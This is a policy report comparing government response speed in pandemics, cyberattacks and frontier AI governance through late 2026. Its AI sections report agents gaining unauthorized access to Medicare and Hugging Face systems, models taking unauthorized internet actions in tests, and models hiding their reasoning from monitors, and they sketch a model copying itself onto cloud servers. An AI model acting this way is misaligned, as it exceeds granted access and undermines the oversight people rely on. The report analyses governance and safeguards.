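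The 23,000 figure is therefore reasonable evidence that Britain should have acted sooner, but weak evidence that a mandatory lockdown was necessary. The Inquiry thinks that earlier voluntary restrictions might have made one shorter or even unnecessary. Timing also matters less if people have already changed their behavior. *Estimating time-dependent contact*, a study of Ireland and Northern Ireland, found no clear benefit from starting their second lockdowns a week earlier, when contacts between people had already begun to decline.

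Lockdowns were also very expensive. Wood and colleagues put the cost of Britain's measures at about £1 trillion and the benefit at no more than three million years of life. That is over £300,000 per year of life, more than ten times what the health service usually pays per year of life gained from a new drug. They acknowledge that some of the economic damage would have happened without a lockdown. Their argument is stronger against long lockdowns than against early action, which might have made the lockdown shorter.

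Delays continued even after information improved. On October 5, 2020, advisers told the Welsh government that it needed more restrictions, but its two-week "firebreak" lockdown did not begin until October 23. Scotland quickly introduced strict local measures that autumn and avoided a nationwide lockdown, according to the Inquiry. By then officials could see the danger coming, so they spent most of the response lag deciding what to do.

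### How vaccines came within a year

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on January 11, 2020, and Britain approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 326 days later, on December 2. New vaccines had usually taken about a decade, and the mumps vaccine of the 1960s, often cited as the previous record, took about four years.

Scientists had done much of the work before the pandemic began. They had spent decades learning to make vaccines from messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Research on MERS had also taught them how to stabilize the spike protein, which coronaviruses use to enter cells, in the shape the immune system most needs to recognize. The American company Moderna could therefore start testing its vaccine in people on March 16, about nine weeks after the sequence came out.

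In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to shorten the remaining steps. Companies normally finish each stage of testing before paying for the next, and build up production only once they know a vaccine works. Under Warp Speed, they overlapped the stages and prepared their factories during the trials. The government paid for much of this manufacturing "at risk", meaning it would lose the money if a vaccine failed. The trials still needed tens of thousands of volunteers, and enough infections among them to show whether the vaccines worked.

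The U.S. government also agreed in advance to buy doses. In July 2020 it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorized the vaccine. Warp Speed deserves only part of the credit for that vaccine, because Pfizer took no American money for development and its partner BioNTech received German government funding. Warp Speed did more for Moderna, paying for both development and doses.

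Warp Speed supported six vaccines based on three technologies. If each had a 40 percent chance of success and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 95 percent (1 − 0.6⁶). The real chance was probably lower because all six targeted the same spike protein, and all could have failed if that had been the wrong target.

By the end of 2020 the FDA had authorized two of the six vaccines. But only about three million Americans had received a first dose, far short of the government's target of 20 million. Officials had planned vaccine production and shipping much more thoroughly than vaccination itself, which they left largely to states and local health departments.

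Estimates of how many lives COVID-19 vaccines saved differ widely. In 2022 Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that the vaccines had prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year, or 19.8 million when they included deaths missing from official counts. In 2025 John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that the vaccines had prevented about 2.5 million deaths from 2020 to 2024 (range 1.4 million to 4 million). They assumed that COVID-19 killed a smaller share of the people it infected than Watson's team had, and that the vaccines gave less protection.

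### Trying to do it in 100 days

In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready for use within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. For vaccines, this would require developing prototypes for each dangerous family of viruses in advance, so that scientists only need to adapt one when a new virus appears. Manufacturers and regulators would also have to agree beforehand on how to test and produce the adapted vaccine.

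Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late to contain a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 without other measures. If cases doubled every five days, they would double 20 times over that period, growing roughly a millionfold. Governments would still need testing and restrictions on contact to limit the spread until enough people were vaccinated.

The mission also depends on governments paying for research between emergencies. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it was winding down 22 projects on messenger RNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Officials argued that the vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections and that other technologies were better. But messenger RNA vaccines are among the quickest to redesign for a new virus, so the cuts made the 100-day goal harder to reach.

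Governments have moved more slowly on shared rules. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement and adopted one in May 2025. The United States had left the talks that January. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would make a fifth of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as they produced them, and would donate at least half of that share. The agreement gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccination.

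The WHO's members took about three and a half years to adopt the pandemic agreement, whereas scientists had developed, tested and won approval for a COVID-19 vaccine in less than one. The adopted text was also incomplete. Countries left the hardest question, how to share samples of dangerous germs and the benefits of research on them, to an annex with a target date of May 2026. The agreement could not open for signature until they adopted the annex, and it would then need 60 ratifications to take effect.

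### WannaCry

A software patch is far easier to supply than a vaccine, but people still have to install it. On March 14, 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, on May 12, a worm called WannaCry began spreading through that flaw, scrambling files and demanding payment to restore them. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

The US National Security Agency had discovered the flaw and developed a tool to exploit it. Hackers obtained the tool and published it in April, so defenders also had about four weeks of public warning that an attack was possible. Many organizations still had not installed the patch. Some feared it would interfere with other software, and hospitals often could not update medical equipment themselves.

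In England, WannaCry disrupted about a third of the organizations that run public hospitals and forced them to cancel thousands of appointments. Britain's National Audit Office found that the health service's digital agency had told hospitals in March and April to install the patch, but nobody had checked whether they all had. The health department had a plan for responding to a cyberattack but had never tested it locally. When hospitals shut down their email, some staff had to coordinate by WhatsApp on their own phones.

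A private researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped most of the spread that same day. He noticed that the worm tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, and registered the address for about $11 to track infections. He did not know that the worm was programmed to stop if the address responded. Without this luck, the worm would probably have infected many more computers. Six weeks later, another attack, NotPetya, used the same flaw along with other ways of spreading. It could not be stopped this way, and many computers were still unpatched.

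### Preparing for the wrong threat

A plan that officials have practised can still fail if they prepared for a different emergency. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note that pandemic influenza topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020. They argue that Britain's preparations failed because they did not allow for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms.

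That can be only part of the explanation, because influenza also spreads before symptoms appear. Fraser and colleagues estimated its θ at 30 to 50 percent. Speed was a more important difference. Fraser and colleagues put influenza's incubation period at about two days, which makes it almost impossible to trace contacts in time. COVID-19 symptoms took an average of five and a half days to appear, so tracers had a better chance. British planners who expected influenza had little reason to prepare for mass testing and tracing, which might have worked against COVID-19. They had also stockpiled influenza drugs that were useless against a coronavirus.

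British officials held an exercise on MERS, a coronavirus, in 2016, after South Korea's outbreak. It showed that they needed to plan for quarantining contacts, but pandemic planning still focused mainly on influenza. South Korea was better prepared in 2020 partly because its last serious outbreak had happened to involve a similar virus.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend planning around what a government must be able to do in many different emergencies, and they want to extend this approach to AI. The choice of emergencies can still bias the plan. The United States used 15 scenarios to decide what its emergency services needed, and 12 of them involved terrorism. In 2026 Britain assessed 23 national response capabilities and, for the first time, had reviewers look for weaknesses in the assessment.

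Some preparations help against many threats. A law that allows rapid approval of tests works for almost any new disease, and masks protect against many respiratory infections. But stockpiles need regular replacement. The United States used much of its national reserve of masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not fully restocked it by 2020.

Governments can use standing contracts to reserve factories instead of buying finished goods, but factory workers need practice too. In 2012 the US government contracted with Emergent BioSolutions to keep a vaccine plant in Baltimore ready for an emergency. When the plant began making COVID-19 vaccines on a large scale, workers contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with an ingredient from AstraZeneca's, ruining up to 15 million doses. Regular production of other vaccines might have exposed the plant's problems earlier.

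General preparations cannot replace research on particular threats. Operation Warp Speed could pay for trials and factories within months, but it relied on years of earlier coronavirus research, from which scientists had learned which protein to target. Governments have to choose which threats to study before they know which one will arrive, and funding several lines of research protects them if they choose badly.

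## How governments have responded to advanced AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Governments have tried to control it with laws, export restrictions, voluntary agreements and talks with a rival, much as they did with nuclear weapons and dangerous biology. But by December 2026, most of the measures that had taken effect quickly were voluntary, and a company had imposed the best-known halts to frontier training on itself.

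### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission's draft AI Act, proposed in April 2021, regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few practices, such as "social scoring" of citizens by governments, and placed safety duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. Nineteen months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had no obvious place in the draft because people could use it for almost anything.

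EU lawmakers added separate duties for general-purpose models to the AI Act and reached a deal in December 2023, despite late objections from France, Germany and Italy, which preferred codes of conduct. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. Bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, though the Commission could enforce those duties only from August 2026.

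The duties for high-risk uses, the core of the 2021 proposal, will take effect last. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as elevators. The technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

The EU AI Act addresses catastrophic risk mainly through its duties on developers of general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, a power the US government still lacks. But this power gives it little control over a model that a company is still training or using only internally.

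EU lawmakers imposed duties on general-purpose models less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. They would probably have taken longer if a bill had not already been in progress. China moved faster. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and put them into force that August. The Chinese rules are good evidence that a government can regulate AI quickly, but because they mostly concern what chatbots tell the public, they are weak evidence that a government can quickly reduce a catastrophic risk.

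### American orders and state laws

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require companies to tell the government about their largest AI training runs and safety tests. The order worked quickly, but President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it by then.

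California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower law, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's law, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents and takes effect in January 2027.

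*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a new expert report that California Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned. The report recommends that developers prove they can shut their models down and that the state be able to order a shutdown. California is therefore reconsidering a safeguard much like one Newsom rejected two years ago.

### Three bills and a promise

Congress has not yet passed a law on catastrophic risks from AI. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft AI bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they backed the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes as an attempt to avoid a patchwork of state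 rules. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The proposals have since become stricter. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three that were under consideration in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

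Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organizations to check the models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one with a Republican backer, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models, even before a company used them internally. This would cover the period that the EU's withdrawal power largely misses.

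SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would let the government limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, or the resources a developer uses to build it. Hashim and colleagues think officials could use this power to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people.

Most of the SAFE Act would take effect 18 months after passage, so even a law passed in January 2027 would not fully apply until mid-2028. If the length of task that AI agents can complete kept growing at the post-2023 rate measured by METR, it would increase about 18-fold over those 18 months. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halting orders. This is the bill's most useful feature for a fast-moving risk, but if the evaluators start work only when the later measures take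 effect, the Secretary would at first have to rely largely on what companies disclosed.

Companies are trying to influence the outcome. In October the press published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make dangerous models legally harder to block than they are now.

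The White House has relied on promises from AI companies. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee all of this. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. He told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

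The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when officials met the companies. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim to" hold a board committee meeting by then, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The auditors may start a month before the companies have minimum standards for them to check.

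| Measure | First proposed or issued | Takes effect | Can a government enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 for most | Yes |
| US executive order | October 2023 | Within months, until its repeal in January 2025 | In part |
| California's law | January 2025 | January 2026 | Yes, with fines |
| New York's law | March 2025 | January 2027 | Yes, with fines |
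| White House accord | September 2026 | December 2026 and January 2027 | No |
| SAFE AI Act | December 2026 | Mostly 18 months after passage | Yes, if Congress passes it |

California's law took only a year, largely because it requires companies to publish and report information rather than meet new technical standards. The accord is quicker still and calls for more, but the government cannot punish a company that breaks it. It could still serve as a trial run. Its text leaves open the possibility that Congress will one day turn the measures into law, and auditors' experience would help lawmakers decide which ones to require.

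### What governments can see

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government did not learn of the incident until September, Information Age reported in November. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If the agent had done serious damage, officials would have lost about three months in which to limit it.

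The new reporting laws might not have helped. California mainly requires developers to report incidents that cause death or injury, or in which a model deceives its developer in a way that points to a catastrophic danger. An intrusion that hurt nobody may not qualify, and any report would go to California, not Australia. Such intrusions are no longer rare. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and Anthropic and Meta had disclosed their own incidents.

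Governments learn more when they run tests themselves. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, reported that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during a routine test. The institute did not have to wait for either company to report the behavior. According to Kornbluh, the American equivalent, a testing center in the Commerce Department, depends on voluntary cooperation and has about $10 million a year. By comparison, the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion a year overseeing drugs.

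Outside reviewers can also find things that the public cannot. In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also came to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version.

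The review is reassuring about the risk in July but much less so about the risk from later models. If the risk is low because the models are limited, it will rise as they improve unless their safeguards improve too. METR was also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

AI models are becoming harder to monitor. Developers have relied partly on reading the reasoning that models write out while working on a problem. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they can better control what it reveals when asked to. The institute found that no other method could yet fully replace visible reasoning. A law that requires monitoring is less effective if the best monitoring method is becoming less reliable, so governments probably need to fund research on alternatives now, before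 those requirements take effect.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI had taken two separate steps, and news reports give different dates for when it first paused training in 2026. Condon (2026) puts the first pause in July in the Associated Press story *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, while ABC News reported it as new on August 18 in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

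In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately suspended some work with frontier models on its research computers, according to Yicai's *OpenAI：暂时放缓扩展速度* (2026). The July date reported by the Associated Press is consistent with this suspension.

The training pause was a later decision. On August 7, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI's August 18 post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for slowing down. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, for two weeks on its latest models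 intended for release. 刘 (2026) reports in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that some of this training had already resumed when OpenAI announced the pause, so the pause probably began by August 4.

The pause was also narrow. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold, but smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI used the time to build a monitoring system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI estimates that the system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, 刘 reports.

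OpenAI paused training of its latest models again on September 25. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites that summer. One of its research models had also gained limited internet access without permission in September. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards. Reuters reports that training resumed on October 1, but the company did not announce this until October 23.

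These pauses came faster than any government order could have, since no American official had clear legal authority to require a pause. OpenAI stopped even though it was losing money, growing more slowly than Anthropic, and facing complaints from investors. The pauses are therefore fair evidence that a company will accept a short delay after an alarming incident.

Such pauses are weak evidence that companies will stop for long. OpenAI chose what to halt and decided when it was safe to resume, and its competitors did not have to join. 刘 reports doubts that outsiders could verify the new safeguards, or even tell whether a pause was for safety or because a training run was going badly. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring and security. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed those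 affecting its main safeguards, but by October they had not verified this.

After the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974, NIH backed up the researchers' promises with conditions on its grants. No American agency has yet done the equivalent for AI training, which companies mostly pay for themselves.

### Chips and the rivalry with China

Governments have more control over the hardware. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, a Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company sells the machines needed to print their smallest features. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licenses to export advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

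A few stolen chips are not enough to build advanced AI, just as a little stolen nuclear fuel is not enough to build a bomb. But American policy on chip exports has been much less steady than nuclear export control. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. No international agency tracks chips the way the IAEA tracks plutonium.

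Chip smuggling is hard to measure, and a seller's own count cannot replace an inspection because the chips may move after delivery. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a customer, Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang denied knowing of any diversion, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped there. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

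Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centers abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, closed much of this gap by requiring a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule came about four years after the first controls, roughly the average time GAO found for a rulemaking. But the Commerce Department issued it as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency responds to public comments, so most of the delay must have come before officials decided to act.

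The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses foreign computing power entirely. That would slow Moonshot substantially but not stop it. Chinese developers can also train models on the outputs of American ones, and Kornbluh reports that they have used tens of thousands of fake accounts to do so. Export controls on chips do little to prevent this copying, which is closer to the problem that made controls on encryption software fail.

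Restricting China's access to chips does not limit American development, and China has little reason to accept limits that only it must follow. In late September Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate their safety efforts, but the understanding contains no known limit on what either country may build. Afterward Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China "by a lot".

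Like the 1963 hotline, sharing information could still help governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. It would not have helped with the Medicare breach, because the government did not yet know about it.

Trump's confidence in the American lead over China resembles General Groves's confidence in the lead over the Soviet Union in the 1940s. The best Chinese models are only months behind American ones, whereas the Soviet Union needed about four years to match the American bomb. If the United States wants to trade its lead for limits on both sides, it has less time than Truman had.

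### Planning for an AI emergency

Governments also need to plan for a dangerous AI system that is already out of control. Britain's main risk assessment is poorly suited to this. It requires estimating how likely each threat is, and excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of occurring per year. Mengesha and colleagues argue that AI experts disagree too much for such estimates to be useful, and that governments should plan around capabilities instead.

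Suppose an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, officials can work out now who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal power it would need to make the cloud provider shut the computers down.

Mengesha and colleagues built such scenarios for four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, biological attacks using AI, cyberattacks using AI, and a small group using AI to seize power. To avoid choosing only familiar scenarios, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for one scenario for each of the eight combinations.

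They then defined each government capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a model that companies have already deployed. For each scenario, raters judged whether the capability would apply, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether it was indispensable. They also scored how well it would work and how much harm it might do to others. A government can apply its own priorities to these ratings, for example by choosing only capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire.

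In the pilot, raters judged that governments would need to prepare in advance to use most capabilities in time. Existing agencies seemed better equipped for biological attacks and cyberattacks than for loss of control or a seizure of power. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most priorities. But when the team counted only capabilities that could decisively stop a crisis, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios and containing deployed systems in 32 percent.

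Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities in the pilot. If each capability had a 90 percent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 would work would be about 28 percent (0.9¹²). A government could therefore score well on most items of a checklist and still be badly prepared.

The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities on the full list, and only seven scenarios involved a threat to human survival. No more than two people rated each capability, and all the raters belonged to the research team. The team acknowledges that the rankings could easily change with more raters. For now, the method is more useful than the numbers. A government could start by checking whether anyone has the legal authority to contain a deployed model, since that takes lawyers a few weeks and does not depend on the ratings.

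### The case against moving faster

Trump's main objection to stricter rules is that they would help China. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the United States could lose its lead without making anyone safer. The administration also worries about overregulation. According to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), preventing it is one purpose of the administration's AI task force, which has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities.

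The argument that restricting American AI companies would help China is strong against rules that would hold back only those companies for years, but weaker against brief halts. OpenAI's pauses took two weeks and six days, too short to erase a national lead of several months. The argument hardly applies to incident reporting, which takes little time away from development. Chinese companies also face their own government's rules. And if the danger is that developers lose control of their systems, a country gains no advantage by reaching that point first.

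A better objection is that officials may write the wrong rules. The EU began with a law that did not fit ChatGPT, and in 2020 a US authorization requirement delayed COVID-19 tests when the country most needed them. An approval system for AI models could similarly keep a good model from people who would use it for defense. While testing its own security in September, OpenAI found a flaw in a widely used data compression tool, and the tool's developers have released a fix. If regulators had barred OpenAI from using its models even internally, that flaw might have remained.

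This is a good reason to prefer rules that officials can easily revise, as NIH revised its guidelines on recombinant DNA. It does not justify waiting, because regulators will learn little if companies do not have to report what goes wrong. Reporting duties and outside tests are the safest first steps. If the danger turns out to be small, they will have imposed little burden, and regulators can use the results to identify which stricter rules are unnecessary.

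Kornbluh wants Congress to go further and write specific duties into law, with firm deadlines for agencies and default rules that apply if an agency misses them. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984. If the Environmental Protection Agency had not set treatment standards in time, companies would have had to stop burying untreated waste altogether, so both the agency and industry had reason to get the standards finished. The agency issued the last main set in May 1990, the month they were due.

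Such a default is an automatic stop that takes effect when rulemaking is slow, and it has the same weaknesses as other automatic stops. A ban on new models could be very costly if an agency missed its deadline for ordinary reasons, and Congress would probably face pressure to suspend it. It would be easier to keep a milder default, such as making each company's published safety plan legally binding until the agency finishes its rules. Detailed duties in a statute would also be harder to correct than an agency's guidelines. Senator Mark Kelly's proposal partly avoids this problem by giving expert agencies six months to define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards for each.

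A government could also abuse emergency powers by using a halting order to punish a company it disliked or to take control of a powerful model. Congress can reduce this risk by making each order expire after a few weeks unless a court extends it. OpenAI needed only two weeks for its first training pause, so even a short order could give a developer time to correct a serious fault.

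## Judging whether a risk is beyond government control

Governments use research halts, material controls, treaties and emergency orders on the assumption that they can contain a danger if they act early and well enough. Some writers think certain technologies will create dangers that no government can contain, however competent. Officials who keep trying to prevent such a danger waste time they could spend preparing for the harm, but officials who wrongly conclude that a danger can't be contained may give up on one they could have stopped.

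### When knowledge is enough

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave a famous early version of the argument in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which would build machines out of individual molecules.

Joy noted that building a nuclear bomb had required rare materials and secret information, and that biological and chemical weapons programs had usually needed large facilities. The new technologies would need neither the materials nor the facilities. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and people can copy knowledge freely. The products of these technologies might also copy themselves, so a single accident or attack could keep growing. A government would then have to stop every capable person instead of watching a few states.

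Joy doubted that defenses would help. One proposal was to release tiny machines that would protect living things from dangerous ones, like an immune system, but Joy feared that the protective machines might themselves attack the living world. That left "relinquishment", an agreement not to pursue some kinds of knowledge. Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, but that precedent is discouraging because the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own program. Joy accepted that checking compliance would be harder for technologies with large commercial markets, and would require people to give up some privacy.

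The argument's weakest premise is that knowledge alone is enough to build a dangerous technology. The young physicists who designed a bomb from public sources in the 1960s had no fuel for it, and most biologists still buy DNA from suppliers that can refuse an order. Joy also expected the breakthrough in molecular machines within about 20 years, and it has not happened. An AI model with published weights fits the argument better because anyone can copy the file, though running it requires chips.

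### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines a scenario he calls "easy nukes," in which Szilárd discovers a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilárd could persuade other physicists to keep quiet only by explaining the danger, which would spread the secret. A government could close physics departments, but the people it shut out would try to work out why, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. After the first cities had burned, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide them. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make.

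The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from this story. It holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

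- **Limited policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

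Bostrom then distinguishes four ways in which a technology could cause devastation.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even cooperative, well-meaning people miss | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution and research before its first use |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | Stopping nearly every attempt |
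| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Reliable agreements among those actors |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from doing slight harm | Global warming several times worse than the real thing | Rules that nearly every country enforces |

Governments have some experience with most of these types of risk. Ozone depletion was a milder form of Type 2b, and they largely solved it. The nuclear arms race resembled Type 2a, and they have survived it without removing the danger. Something similar to Type 0 but milder happened in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test released 15 megatons of energy instead of the expected 6 or so. The scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion.

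Type 1 is the hardest for governments because it depends on how many people have the ability. Suppose one person in a million would use a devastating technology if they could. If only 10,000 specialists know how, the chance that at least one would use it is about 1 percent. If 10 million people know how, the chance is over 99.9 percent. Halving the share of dangerous people would barely lower the second figure, but keeping the technology difficult to use would lower it far more. Bostrom makes a similar point about new biotechnology, which may at first require a particular kind of laboratory. Screening the staff could then delay misuse by several years.

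Bostrom considers the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more skeptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Overcoming Bias, 2018), he writes that he had seen no data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who also found no strong trend and noted that heavy weapons need large support teams.

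This is a good reply to people who say that the danger from small groups has been rising steadily. It is weaker against Bostrom, whose hypothesis needs only one sudden jump. A graph of past attacks would look flat until someone discovered an easy way to make nuclear weapons. Without a trend, though, nobody can predict whether or when such a discovery will come, which matters a great deal if the proposed remedy is expensive.

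### Surveillance strong enough to work

The general defense Bostrom describes against Type 1 vulnerabilities is very demanding because it requires states to watch everyone closely enough to interrupt an attack during its preparation. Narrower measures cannot be relied on in every case, because secrecy fails if others can repeat a discovery, material controls fail if the ingredients are widely available, and threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die.

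Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI would analyze the recordings in real time and alert an officer to anything suspicious. If this cost about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 percent of global output. States would probably have to build the system before they needed it, since a dangerous discovery might leave them only days to act.

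Bostrom admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later government uses the system to crush its opponents. One safeguard would be to require several independent bodies to approve each use. It is doubtful that this would stop a determined government, since one that controlled the police could probably also pressure those bodies.

Even total surveillance might not be reliable enough. If one in a million people attempted an attack, there would be about 8,000 attackers worldwide. A system that stopped 99 percent of them would let about 80 succeed, which with easy nukes would mean 80 ruined cities. If a single release of a disease were enough to cause a catastrophe, a 90 percent chance of stopping everyone would require stopping each attacker with about 99.999 percent reliability.

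Surveillance would not solve the other types either. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' power to tax, conscript and persuade their citizens, so more domestic control could make Type 2a worse.

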